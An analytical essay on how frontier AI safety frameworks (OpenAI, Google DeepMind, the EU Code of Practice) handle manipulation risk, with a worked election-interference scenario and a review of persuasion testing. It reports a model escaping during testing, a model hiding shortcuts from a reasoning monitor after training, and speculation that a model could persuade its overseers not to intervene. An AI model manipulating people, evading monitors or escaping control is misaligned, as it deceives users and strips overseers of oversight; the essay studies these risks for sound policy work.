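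A worse problem is that counting the trade losses at all would require OpenAI to judge which party's policies do damage, and no company should have that role. A government that won fairly and then left the same agreement would have cost the economy just as much. If the trade losses measured the harm of the manipulation, a campaign that tipped the election towards the party that wanted to stay would count as harmless, or even beneficial.

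A stolen election deprives voters of their say in who governs them. That loss is the same whichever party benefits, and it cannot be measured in deaths or dollars. A better threshold for catastrophic risk would be based on the election itself, such as whether the manipulation campaign could plausibly have changed the result or how many voters it deceived.

A defender of the current thresholds can point out that deaths and financial losses are comparatively easy to check. People of every party agree that 50 deaths are a catastrophe, but they often disagree about whether an election was stolen. A defender can also argue that a framework covering every serious social harm would address none of them well. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their magnitude, and that the rest of its safety work deals with many lesser harms.

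That defence would be stronger if OpenAI applied the bar consistently. It tracks AI self-improvement, where the "High" threshold is a model that helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer working as their assistant. Reaching that threshold would not directly kill anyone, but OpenAI tracks it because research might then accelerate, and faster research might later outrun human oversight. That is a reasonable argument, but it means OpenAI accepts an indirect and uncertain route to disaster for self-improvement. Manipulation that helps an authoritarian party into power is at least as easy to connect to large-scale harm.

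Some election scenarios would meet the existing thresholds. Violence after Kenya's disputed presidential election of December 2007 killed more than a thousand people. AI played no part in it, but an AI campaign that convinced one side of a divided country that the other had rigged the count could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths. Radsch's comment about context brings to mind settings like this, which a developer thinking only about elections in rich, stable democracies could easily miss.

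OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines systemic risk as a material risk of severe harm, "including" the risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Because these figures are only examples of severe harm, OpenAI could set a separate severity threshold for manipulation without changing the definition, but so far it hasn't.

### Whether a changed government can be reversed

The remaining criterion is met if people feel the severe harm as soon as it occurs, or if the harm is inevitable because no feasible measure can remedy it. Mowshowitz found that only this criterion could technically explain why persuasion was excluded. The reasoning would be that opinions change gradually and can change back.

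An election campaign may last for months, but the result comes on one night and power changes hands soon afterwards. On that view, a manipulated election is close enough to instantaneous to qualify. If OpenAI looks instead at the slow change in opinion before the vote, the harm has to be irremediable to qualify, which is harder to show.

Most countries can replace a government at the next election, usually within four or five years, and courts can sometimes act sooner. In 2024 a Romanian court annulled an election before anyone had taken office, and Romanians voted again the following May. In Malawi, judges annulled the 2019 presidential election after the declared winner had governed for months, and the opposition candidate won the rerun.

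The Malawian judges had physical evidence, including results sheets altered with correction fluid. Manipulation of voters leaves no such evidence, because the ballots are genuine and the count is correct. A judge would have to decide that enough people would have voted differently without the campaign, and the secret ballot makes that almost impossible to establish. Annulment also cancels the votes of people the campaign never reached.

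Even when a country reverses an election result, it cannot undo everything the winner did in office. A later government can rejoin a trade agreement, but it cannot bring back soldiers who died in a war its predecessor started. Some winners also change the electoral rules or take control of the courts and the press, so the next election no longer offers a fair chance to remove them.

Reversibility therefore varies a good deal from country to country. Voters can repair most of the harm in a country with independent courts and short terms of office, but in a fragile democracy a single election victory may be enough to prevent them from doing so. Developers usually release the same model in both kinds of country, so it is hard to justify leaving manipulation out of the catastrophic risks because it is reversible.

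Mowshowitz agrees with OpenAI that society's ability to deal with a harm after it starts is a good reason to leave that harm out of the framework. But he objects that persuasion might prevent such a response, because the people who would need to undo the harm "would be persuaded not to". He adds that a model at the old critical level could presumably convince those who talk to it that it is not at that level. He describes OpenAI's concerns about persuasion as "mundane and reversible", but does not expect the threat to stay that way.

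Ordinary propaganda already makes its effects somewhat harder to reverse, because voters whom a campaign has won over rarely ask for the election to be rerun. It is much more speculative that a model could persuade its own overseers not to intervene. Akbulut and colleagues found that a model could change people's beliefs and behaviour, which is a much weaker ability than convincing almost anyone to act against their own interests.

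But a preparedness framework is supposed to deal with abilities that models do not have yet, and OpenAI's recent history shows how quickly they can arrive. In April 2025, the company had no model at the Critical level in any category and expected to update the framework before it built one. By September 2026, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, but it had not finished the update. This supports Mowshowitz's earlier complaint that OpenAI's new method for unknown dangers was to revise the framework once they became known.

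The Hugging Face breach is relevant to the choice between testing and monitoring. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that escaped because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The new monitoring adds roughly 20% to computing costs, so OpenAI requires it only for training its more capable models and for some uses of Astra.

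This incident involved hacking during testing, but the same difficulty applies to chatbots that manipulate the public. Close monitoring is expensive, so a company has to decide which models need it, and it cannot decide sensibly without some estimate of what each model can do. This is a reason to keep testing before release, even if monitoring is the best safeguard against manipulation.

### Slower harm and social defences

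In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its own. The category covers models that could cause severe harm by changing people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The company said the addition built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people, and that it would keep investing in ways to measure the risk.

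It recommends only fairly light security against the theft of such a model, because harm from manipulation would build up more slowly than harm from, say, a biological weapon, and because society has its own defences. For instance, voters hear from rival parties and journalists, and many already distrust what they read online.

OpenAI could cite much the same facts for treating manipulation as reversible, but Google DeepMind draws a more modest conclusion from them. If harm arrives slowly and people can resist it, a developer can reasonably put less effort into protecting the model, but that isn't a reason to stop assessing how manipulative the model is.

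Slow harm gives society time to respond only if someone notices it, which weakens the argument for light security. A developer cannot monitor a stolen model running on a thief's private computers, and rival parties and journalists cannot answer what a chatbot tells a voter in private. However, a propagandist who can download an open-weight model of similar ability has little reason to steal one. As long as such models exist, stronger security at Google DeepMind would not prevent many influence operations, so light security seems defensible where the risk is campaigns aimed at the public.

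### Manipulating a few decision-makers

A model could also manipulate a few people whose decisions have large consequences, such as central bankers, military commanders, the officials who certify an election result, or the employees who decide whether a new model is safe to release. Much of the argument for treating manipulation as a lesser risk does not apply in these cases.

| | Manipulating voters | Manipulating a few decision-makers |
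|---|---|---|
| Who must change their minds | Hundreds of people to millions, depending on the margin | One person or a small committee |
| Severity | Hard to express in deaths or dollars | One decision could pass either of OpenAI's lines |
| What AI adds | Scale, at a price that small groups can afford | An adviser that officials consult all day and may come to trust |
| Existing defences | Rival campaigns, journalists, platforms | Colleagues, legal checks, second opinions |
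| Traces left behind | Patterns across many accounts and posts | Perhaps a single private conversation |
| Chance of reversal | Often, at the next election | None for some decisions, such as a military strike |

A defence minister might use a chatbot to summarise intelligence during a border crisis after someone has secretly instructed the model to favour escalation. The model could invent nothing and still put the most alarming reports first, describe the cautious options as weak, and remind the minister of a predecessor whose hesitation ended in disgrace. If the minister orders a strike, thousands of people may die within days. This scenario meets the severity criterion without any argument about how to value a vote, and the harm is immediate and permanent.

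One difficulty with this scenario is that ministers have staff and generals around them, and most countries require several people to agree before they use force. Spies and lobbyists have cultivated officials for centuries, but AI adds a new risk because many officials might consult the same model. One hidden instruction could then slant the advice in several offices at once and leave colleagues less able to correct each other. The scenario is also hard to test, because few ministers will volunteer for an experiment and students who play ministers in a simulation are a doubtful substitute.

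OpenAI kept parts of this risk in its 2025 framework under other names. One Research Category, Long-range Autonomy, covers models that carry out an attack without human direction, "including successful social engineering attacks when needed". Social engineering means tricking people into giving access or information. Another, Undermining Safeguards, includes deception by a model that is trying to weaken the controls on it. So OpenAI treats the manipulation of a few people as a possible route to catastrophe, but only when the model itself does the manipulating. A foreign service or an insider who uses a model to manipulate a minister fits neither category. The *Frontier Governance Framework* could cover that case because its definition refers to distorting human behaviour in general, but all its examples are campaigns aimed at the public.

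For manipulation of voters, the five criteria support a position close to Google DeepMind's, in which a developer tests for manipulation before release but accepts lighter security than it would for a weapons risk. OpenAI has a fair case for not making manipulation of voters a tracked category today, but not for also leaving it out of the Research Categories. The case for treating manipulation as a catastrophic risk is much stronger when the targets are a few decision-makers.

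Monitoring after release is also more useful against campaigns aimed at voters than against the manipulation of one minister. A campaign has to produce many messages, and investigators can look for patterns in them. The manipulation of a minister may look like an ordinary briefing to anyone who doesn't know about the hidden instruction. A defence ministry may also run the model on its own secure systems, where the developer cannot read the conversations. In that case, the developer's last chance to find out how readily the model manipulates people is before handing it over.

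## Writing risk scenarios and thresholds for manipulation

A test result can change a release decision only if the developer has decided beforehand which result would be too dangerous. The EU *Code of Practice* (2025) therefore asks companies that sign its safety chapter to document each systemic risk. They must describe scenarios in which the risk might occur, model how the AI could lead to the harm, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. They must also define tiers of capability, name the safeguards each tier would require, and forecast when one of their models will pass the highest tier reached so far. A company must complete this assessment before it puts a model on the EU market, and may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable.

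Developers have several years of practice writing risk scenarios and thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks, but very little for manipulation, and they don't yet agree on what counts as manipulation.

### Three definitions compared

Google DeepMind added manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. Version 3.1 (2026) sets one capability threshold for it, which Google calls a "critical capability level". A model reaches this level if its interactions with people can "systematically and substantially" change what they believe and do in certain high-stakes settings, and if this could reasonably result in additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. Google labels the level exploratory and expects that it may change substantially.

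| | EU Code | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is influenced | Large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | People in "identified high stakes contexts", which Google does not list | The public, in all the examples |
| What changes | Behaviour or beliefs | Beliefs and behaviour | Behaviour; the examples add public opinion |
| Means | Persuasion, deception or personalised targeting | "Manipulative capabilities", used in interactions with the model | Influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns |
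| Harm | Damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights, with no figure | Severe harm, with no figure | Damage to democratic processes; the general examples of 50 deaths or $1 billion also apply |

The EU Code has the widest definition. It covers both a minister who takes slanted advice from a chatbot and a voter who argues with a fake account, and it stresses long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. Its weakness is that it includes "persuasion", so only the phrase "strategic distortion" excludes a chatbot that gives a million voters accurate reasons to support a hospital tax. The Code's glossary defines deception but not distortion, persuasion or manipulation, so each company has to decide for itself which persuasion falls in the category.

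OpenAI copied the Code's definitions for cyberattacks and weapons almost word for word, but wrote its own for manipulation. Its definition leaves out decision-makers, personalised targeting and long conversations, and its examples are campaigns aimed at the public. Monitoring after release works best against such campaigns and worst against the private manipulation of an official, which OpenAI left out. Its definition therefore makes its preference for monitoring look more reasonable than the Code's definition would, though OpenAI may not have intended this.

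Google's category is narrower in a different way, because it covers only misuse, where someone exploits the model to cause harm. A chatbot might learn in training to keep users talking through flattery and guilt, and then use both on political subjects without being asked to. The Code treats a tendency to manipulate as a possible source of systemic risk, but such a chatbot would not fit Google's manipulation level. Google also considers misuse by its own staff, and concludes that background checks and access restrictions are enough for now.

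Version 3.1 of Google's framework added a second, lower kind of threshold for harm that is significant but not severe. Google set one for weapons and one for models that might undermine human control, but none for manipulation. A model that could help someone win a mayoral election by manipulating voters would therefore probably not reach any level in the framework.

### Whether mass-produced content counts

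Read literally, Google's phrase "interactions with the model" excludes leaflets, articles, fake news sites and videos from the level, however many of them a model can produce. Someone who reads an AI-written post on Facebook has not interacted with the model, and the propagandist who requested the post has interacted with it but hasn't changed their beliefs.

The Code's signatories belong to a taskforce, chaired by the European Commission's AI Office, that works out how to apply the Code. At its third meeting, in March 2026, they mainly discussed identifying manipulation scenarios and forecasting when models might reach higher levels of capability, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, a summary by a civil society project on digital policy.

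Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, sorts manipulation scenarios by the context in which a person is exposed: a chatbot, a third party's application, an AI agent, or content that spreads. These categories are useful for checking Google's wording, which covers all of them except content that spreads. A voter who talks to Gemini, or to a campaign's app built on Gemini, is plainly interacting with the model. So is a voter who exchanges private messages with a fake account that an agent runs, even if she believes the account belongs to a neighbour.

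Google's general description of the risk is broader than its level. It covers any misuse of highly manipulative models that could cause large-scale harm, and Google also mentions society's defences against "large-scale misuse". But only reaching the level triggers the extra safeguards, and a model that wrote unusually effective propaganda but was only average in conversation would not reach it.

There is a case for drawing the line there, because a post is the same for everyone who sees it, so journalists and rival parties can answer it. But a developer that follows Google should still write a separate scenario for content spread to many people. The danger of such content comes from its volume, its low cost and its ability to avoid detection, and a test of how well the model argues would not measure any of these.

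### Whether OpenAI's missing tier complies with the EU Code

OpenAI signed the Code and wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to comply with it. The difficulty arises in four steps.

1. The Code names four "specified systemic risks" that every signatory to the safety chapter must assess. Harmful manipulation is one of them.
2. Measure 4.1 requires tiers for each risk. The company must define them in terms of model capabilities, make them measurable, and include at least one tier that the model has not reached.
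3. If tiers don't suit a risk, the company may use other criteria, but not for any of the four specified risks.
4. OpenAI's chapter on tiers has a heading for harmful manipulation. Under it OpenAI writes that "this risk tier is subject to further research", but it does not describe a tier.

On a strict reading, this breaks the commitment. There is an exception for risks that tiers might not suit, but it excludes manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory, but it also calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory and published those anyway. Google also published its manipulation level while calling it exploratory.

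Another gap, besides the missing tier, is that OpenAI currently estimates probability and severity only for the other three risks, although Measure 3.4 requires an estimate for each. This would not be hard to fix, since the Code accepts a rating as simple as "moderate". Measure 3.2 also requires state-of-the-art model evaluations for each risk, which is difficult to reconcile with OpenAI's view that monitoring suits many manipulation risks better. In July 2026 the AI Office discussed with signatories how information about real-world use could support the assessment of systemic risks. According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, such information could complement evaluations before release, which falls short of letting it replace them.

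On a lenient reading, OpenAI's full Safety and Security Framework might contain a manipulation tier that the company chose not to publish. OpenAI describes its public document as a summary of that longer framework. Signatories must give the AI Office the full framework without redactions, but they have to publish only a summary, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

The Code is also voluntary, so departing from Measure 4.1 would not automatically break the law. A company can try to show in other ways that it meets Article 55 of the AI Act, which requires it to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Code also calls for "appropriate" tiers, and OpenAI could argue that no appropriate tier exists while the science is this immature.

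The last argument is weak because it would reopen the exception that the drafters closed. The argument about the summary is better, but OpenAI writes in the same document that it is in the early stages of developing an approach to manipulation, so the confidential version is unlikely to contain a finished tier. The published text does not meet Measure 4.1, but whether OpenAI has broken its commitment depends on the confidential version, which only the company and the regulator can read.

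Google's position is better because it defines a critical level for manipulation in terms of capability, but it does not quantify "substantially" or "severe scale". Google also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below each critical level, which may draw on test results and expert judgement. These could supply the missing numbers, but Google does not publish one for manipulation.

OpenAI could comply without changing its view of monitoring. The Code separates the tier, which determines when a company must act, from the safeguards the company then applies. OpenAI could therefore define a manipulation tier, test models against it, and name monitoring as the main safeguard for any model that reaches it.

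### Enforcement since August 2026

Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Act's duties already apply to recent models, but companies generally have until August 2027 to comply for models they put on the market before August 2025, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

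The procedural rules in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) are strong on paper. The Commission can demand access to a model's parameters and source code, including every level of access the developer's own employees have. It can make the company switch off logging so that the company cannot watch the evaluation. In urgent cases, if it finds an apparent breach, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. The AI Office could therefore test a model for manipulation itself, without waiting for OpenAI to define a risk tier for it.

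It would have to do so with few people. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the evaluation unit's staff at 36. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter had recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Companies whose models carry systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, which could in principle cover manipulation. The publicly known follow-up concerns other risks. In October, Euronews reported on a first enforcement test over incidents at laboratories, which involved OpenAI and Anthropic. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes further questions to the two companies about how many incidents occurred, how they affected the EU, what the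 companies changed afterwards, and whether new models are becoming harder to monitor.

No publicly reported action has dealt with a missing manipulation tier. The AI Office has 36 evaluators and a series of security incidents to investigate, so it has obvious reasons to give the tier lower priority. OpenAI can't safely treat the lack of action as approval, but other companies have little reason to hurry while nobody has challenged OpenAI's entry.

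### What other developers have committed to

Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral have signed the Code, and *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* reports that xAI signed only the safety chapter. All four have therefore accepted the same duty to define a measurable manipulation tier. Meta has not signed and has made no promise about tiers, but it must still assess systemic risks under the AI Act if its models are classed as posing them.

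METR's December 2025 comparison of companies' public frameworks did not list manipulation among the risks that Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft or xAI covered, and it did not include Mistral. The comparison is now a year old, and any of the signatories may have given the AI Office a manipulation tier since then without publishing it. The Code doesn't require a company to publish even a summary if all its models are about as safe as ones already assessed.

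METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is written for a hypothetical developer, though readers could mistake it for a real company's framework. It shows two versions side by side, from August and November 2025, which METR offers as a template without endorsing them as an ideal. In the entry for manipulation, both versions quote the Code's definition and note that "a measurable risk tier should be defined", but give only an ellipsis for the tier. This gap is informative because METR knows these frameworks well and still could not fill it in.

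The template's safeguards against manipulation include not training a model to covertly influence users' opinions, publishing its system prompt, and working with social media platforms that use the model. The November version adds monitoring for large-scale political propaganda. The August version provides sample scenarios for cyberattacks, weapons, automated AI research and deceptive models, but none for manipulation.

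METR gives an example of measurable tiers for cyberattacks. A model reaches the first tier if it succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. The second tier raises this to 40 hours. A developer can run the challenges and count the successes. A manipulation tier would also need a quantity that developers can measure, and a risk scenario is the natural place to look for one.

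### A scenario worked from actor to threshold

Suppose a foreign government pays a consultancy to make the leading party lose a national election. The harm in this scenario is a changed election result. The country casts 6 million votes, and the party would win by 12,000 without interference. The consultancy subscribes to a commercial language model and opens 500 social media accounts under invented local names. Each account starts 40 private conversations a day for 60 days. The model poses as a neighbour who has lost faith in the party and tailors its messages to what each voter has posted publicly. If a voter's mother is ill, for instance, it keeps bringing up the party's record on hospitals and invents a ward closure.

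All three definitions cover this case, as long as Google counts elections among its high-stakes contexts. The threshold is based on how persuasive the model would have to be for the plan to work.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Voters contacted | 500 accounts × 40 conversations × 60 days, each with a different voter | 1,200,000 |
| Voters who reply and keep talking | 1 in 5 | 240,000 |
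| Those who intend to vote for the leading party | Half | 120,000 |
| Votes that must switch | Each switch to the runner-up closes the gap by two | Just over 6,000, or 5% of the 120,000 |
| Switches needed straight after the conversation | Half of the voters change back before polling day | 10% |
| Threshold with a safety margin | Half the level needed, in case the test underestimates the model | 5% |

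Persuasion alone isn't enough for a tier, because a skilled human canvasser might do as well in a single conversation. The model adds scale. Without it, holding 20,000 conversations a day would take 400 employees at 50 each, and the consultancy could not have hired that many discreetly. The tier therefore needs a second condition about staffing. It might read: with its safeguards removed, and while posing as a local resident, the model persuades at least 5 in every 100 supporters of a party to switch to its main rival, compared with a control group, and ten people can use it to hold 20,000 such conversations a day. A developer can measure the first part in an experiment with volunteers and the second in an exercise with simulated voters.

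The 5% threshold depends mostly on assumptions that have nothing to do with the model. Some of these are guesses about facts, such as how many strangers reply to a political message and how soon voters change back. The assumed reply rate of one in five is generous, and if only one voter in twenty replied, the threshold would rise from 5% to 20%. Better evidence could narrow these guesses.

Evidence cannot settle the other assumptions. A gap of 12,000 votes is 0.2% of the total, and most national elections are not that close. With a gap of 60,000 votes, or 1%, the threshold would be 25%. One reason to assume the smaller gap is that many countries vote every year, and a consultancy with many clients can wait for a close race. The objection is that almost any influence, including the weather, can change a close enough election. The company also has to choose the size of the safety margin, which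 the EU Code requires but does not specify.

A developer that wanted a threshold its model would never reach could take one from this table without writing anything false. Under the Code, companies should justify their tiers as well as state them, and for manipulation the justification matters more than the number. A political scientist could challenge the assumed reply rate and vote gap if the developer published them, but would have much less to dispute in a word such as "substantially".

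Thresholds for other risks also depend on judgement. The point at which hacking becomes a systemic risk, eight hours of expert work, is a chosen cutoff, and METR concedes that there is no clear mapping from benchmark scores to real-world harm. So the need for judgement is not a good reason for a developer to leave out a tier for manipulation.

A model could also pass the 5% mark through honest argument, which is a harder problem. The consultancy's false identities make its whole operation deceptive, but the experiment counts every voter who switches, whether the argument was fair or not. The Code lets a company include a model's tendencies in a tier's criteria as long as capability remains one of them. The developer could add a third condition, that the model uses invented facts or emotional pressure when instructed to in more than a stated share of conversations. Setting that share would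 require another judgement. The condition would also exclude from the tier a model that runs 500 false identities and argues fairly from each, even though that is still an influence operation.

Baselines also matter when the developer decides how to handle a model that has reached the tier. Google measures the extra harm against a world without generative AI, but when it decides whether to release a model, it also considers what other public models can do. If an open-weight model can already run the consultancy's conversations, one more such model adds little risk, and the company could release its own with modest safeguards. Every developer could use the others' models to justify its own release in this way. According to CADE, the AI Office told signatories at the July meeting that a company should relax its safety approach in response to riskier competitors only in exceptional circumstances.

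If the developer finds that its current model already meets the tier, the Code requires it to set a higher one, because every model must have at least one tier above it. For the consultancy scenario, the developer could keep the 5% and reduce the staff from ten people to one, or require that the accounts survive the full 60 days while a platform tries to find and remove them.

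## Testing a model for manipulation before release

How a developer tests a model partly determines whether it reaches a persuasion threshold, such as the 5% of supporters in the consultancy scenario. The developer has to decide whom the model talks to, what to compare it with, how strongly to tell it to manipulate, whether to record opinions or actions, and what result should cause alarm.

### Benchmarks, simulated users and volunteers

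The cheapest option is a fixed benchmark, a set of prompts or a game that software can run and score thousands of times. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the company's only test for harmful manipulation was MakeMeSay, a word game from OpenAI. One model has a secret codeword, which it can't use, and must get a second model to say it within 15 turns. The first model loses if the second guesses the codeword. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games against a small xAI model, compared with 13% for the older Grok 4. xAI called the game "particularly simple" and concluded that Grok 4.20 did not pose significant risks through advanced persuasion.

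This reasoning is flawed because MakeMeSay measures the wrong ability. The risk that xAI describes is large-scale disinformation, and tricking a small model into saying "pineapple" has little to do with talking a voter out of supporting a party. The reasoning would otherwise be sound, since a model that fails an easy test of some ability will usually fail a hard one too. Grok 4.20 also did worse at the game than its predecessor but better on most of xAI's other capability tests, which suggests that the game is a poor guide to what a model can do.

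A developer that tests a model for manipulation in one environment learns little about how it would behave in another, and adding more scenarios doesn't necessarily help. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) tested six leading models in 13,590 scenarios across six environments, from negotiations to office-style tasks for AI agents, and ranked the models by how often they manipulated. The average correlation between the rankings in different environments was 0.055, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean no relationship. The causes of manipulation also differed. Instructions and incentives mattered most when a model could gain by misrepresenting what it would do later, while the difficulty of the task mattered most when it could gain by misrepresenting a fact.

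A developer can get closer to a real conversation by having a second model play the voter. In a Google DeepMind study published in March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues simulated users who were either well informed or not, and who tended either to resist the model or to defer to it. Because no real person could be harmed, the researchers could instruct the model to behave more aggressively than they could with human participants. But the model used manipulative tactics more often with simulated users than with real ones: in 64.5% of replies versus 30.3% when told to manipulate, and 22.3% versus 8.8% without that instruction. The researchers think this is probably because real and simulated participants behave differently in conversation.

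Tests with simulated users can cheaply show what kinds of manipulation a model tries. Only tests with human participants can show whether it changes anyone's mind, but these are slower and much more expensive because the developer has to get ethical approval and recruit and pay the participants.

### How Google DeepMind designed its study

The Google DeepMind study tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments, one on each of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) in each of three countries. The 10,101 participants came from online platforms where people do small tasks for pay, with 3,590 in Britain, 3,749 in the United States and 2,762 in India.

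In the policy experiments, each participant rated a proposal from 0 to 100. Americans might be asked whether police should be allowed to use live facial recognition in public, and Indians whether a cash payment should replace all farm subsidies. Some participants then discussed the proposal with the model for at least five exchanges, while the control group read six flip cards. Finally, everyone rated the proposal again.

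The control group's six cards all argued for the same side, so that group also received one-sided persuasion. The experiment measured how much more persuasive a conversation is than a leaflet. If 30 voters in 100 changed their minds after a chat and 20 in 100 did after a leaflet, the measured effect would be 10 in 100. Leaflets are a sensible comparison for elections because any campaign can print them. The measured effect would be larger if the control group had read nothing, and probably smaller if skilled human canvassers had spoken to them. A developer can therefore make the same model look more or less persuasive by changing the control group.

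The researchers gave the model one of two sets of hidden instructions. In what they call explicit steering, they named a side for the model to argue for and told it to use particular manipulative tactics. In non-explicit steering, they named a side but told the model not to invent information or deceive anyone. The foreign consultancy would want explicit steering, while a party's official chatbot might use something like non-explicit steering.

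A developer that tests only its model's default behaviour may underestimate the risk of misuse. In xAI's audit, Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse in 18% of agent scenarios, but in 32% when the testers replaced its system prompt. xAI attributed the higher rate to the model having become better at following system prompts, which customers presumably want.

The researchers measured effects on both beliefs and actions. They recorded a flipped belief if a participant who initially disagreed with the model crossed the midpoint of the scale to the model's side. They recorded a strengthened belief if a participant who already agreed or was neutral moved at least halfway from their starting point to the end of the scale. Participants could also sign a petition, and could donate some of a $3, £3 or ₹180 bonus to a campaign group. The groups were invented, but participants did not know this until the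 researchers debriefed them at the end.

The finance and health experiments followed the same pattern. In the finance experiment, participants divided an imaginary $1,000, or a similar sum, between a safe fund and a risky one, and could then stake a small bonus on their choice. In the health experiment, they chose between two invented food supplements and could give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

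### What the study found

Akbulut and colleagues report most results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. In the policy experiments, 508 people initially disagreed with a model given the milder instructions. Of these, 232 switched to its side and 276 did not, so the odds of switching were 232 divided by 276, or 0.84. Of the 553 people whose cards argued against their initial view, 174 switched and 379 did not, for odds of 0.46. The odds ratio is 0.84 divided by 0.46, or 1.83. A ratio of 1 would mean that the conversation worked no better than the cards.

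An odds ratio of 1.83 doesn't mean that 83% more people changed their minds. The model flipped 46% of its opponents and the cards flipped 31%, so it won over about 14 more people in every 100. The counts in the paper give these percentages for all three subjects:

| People who flipped to the side argued for | Cards | Model told to persuade without deceiving | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
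| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The model was most effective on finance, where its advantage over the cards was about twice as large as on policy. On health, under the milder instructions, it did no better than the cards. This may be partly because the health cards, which were presented as reviews from focus groups, were unusually persuasive. Participants also found the model repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, perhaps because its safety training made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

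The effect on policy was smaller when people had to act than when they only gave an opinion. Among all participants, including those who agreed with the model from the start, 51% either flipped or strengthened their view under the milder instructions, compared with 40% of those who read cards. For the petition, the figures were 39% and 34%. For the donation, they were 15% and 12%, a gap that could easily have arisen by chance. A test that measured only opinions would not have shown this decline. It is hard to say which of these measures a vote most resembles, because voting takes some effort but costs no money.

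Few participants seem to have realised how one-sided the model was. They rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, that it had given them a balanced and objective perspective on the policy. The average was 3.70 under the milder instructions and 3.50 when the model was manipulating them. Both are above the midpoint, although the model had secret instructions to argue for one side in every conversation. A developer therefore can't rely on user complaints to reveal that an operator has slanted a chatbot.

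### Why counting tactics is not enough

To measure manipulative propensity, the researchers used another language model to count uses of eight tactics in the policy conversations: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning a group of people, casting doubt on other people or institutions, casting doubt on the participant's own perceptions, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency.

The instruction to manipulate raised the share of replies with at least one manipulative tactic from 8.8% to 30.3%, but it made no statistically significant difference to whether people changed their minds about policy. The odds ratio for flipped beliefs was 2.10 with the instruction and 1.83 without it.

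Counting tactics alone would have made the model look more than three times as manipulative under explicit steering, even though it was hardly more effective. Underestimating a model's influence is the more dangerous mistake for elections. A developer could train its model to avoid all eight tactics, report a count close to zero, and release it even though it changes just as many minds.

A non-significant difference doesn't prove that the two sets of instructions were equally effective, and the pattern did not hold on every topic. On health, the model flipped 55% of its opponents when told to manipulate, significantly more than the 41% it flipped otherwise. On finance, manipulation helped to strengthen existing beliefs but not to flip them. The researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, so nobody knows whether the model used more of them on health.

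Participants were less likely to side with the model in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it maligned a group or cast doubt on other people and institutions. This doesn't show that fear backfires, because the model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting.

The counts are also uncertain, because it is often a matter of opinion whether a warning about crime, for example, is an honest argument or an appeal to fear. The counting model agreed with expert labels 95% of the time on clear examples. On a set of difficult cases, it agreed with ordinary human raters only 57% of the time, though its judgements were somewhat closer to those of experts.

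A developer that trains against such a count may also make it less reliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. That case concerned shortcuts on tasks, not manipulation, but a model trained to avoid phrases that a counting program recognises could plausibly learn subtler ways to apply the same pressure.

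Developers should still count manipulative tactics. Trying to bypass someone's reasoning is wrong even when it fails, and it is useful to know that Gemini 3 Pro did this in 8.8% of its replies without being told to. Persuasive efficacy also includes the effect of ordinary one-sided argument. That effect was probably large here, since the model was almost as persuasive on policy when told not to deceive. This fits with large trials of political persuasion, in which the amount of factual information in a model's answers mattered most. Developers therefore need both measurements and shouldn't substitute one for the other.

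### How Google judged its Gemini models

Google uses tests of this kind to decide whether a model has reached an alert threshold, which is set slightly below its critical capability level for manipulation. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an experiment with 610 people in Britain. Some talked to a Gemini model that had instructions to persuade them and a list of optional manipulative tactics, while the rest read cards.

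Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models changed more minds than the cards on most measures, but the two models did not differ significantly from each other. Google relied mainly on this lack of a significant difference, because its critical level concerns what someone could achieve by misusing the model. It concluded that the results did not come near the alert threshold. Outside testers sent Gemini 3 Pro about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and harm to democracy, and found a low rate of overtly harmful answers.

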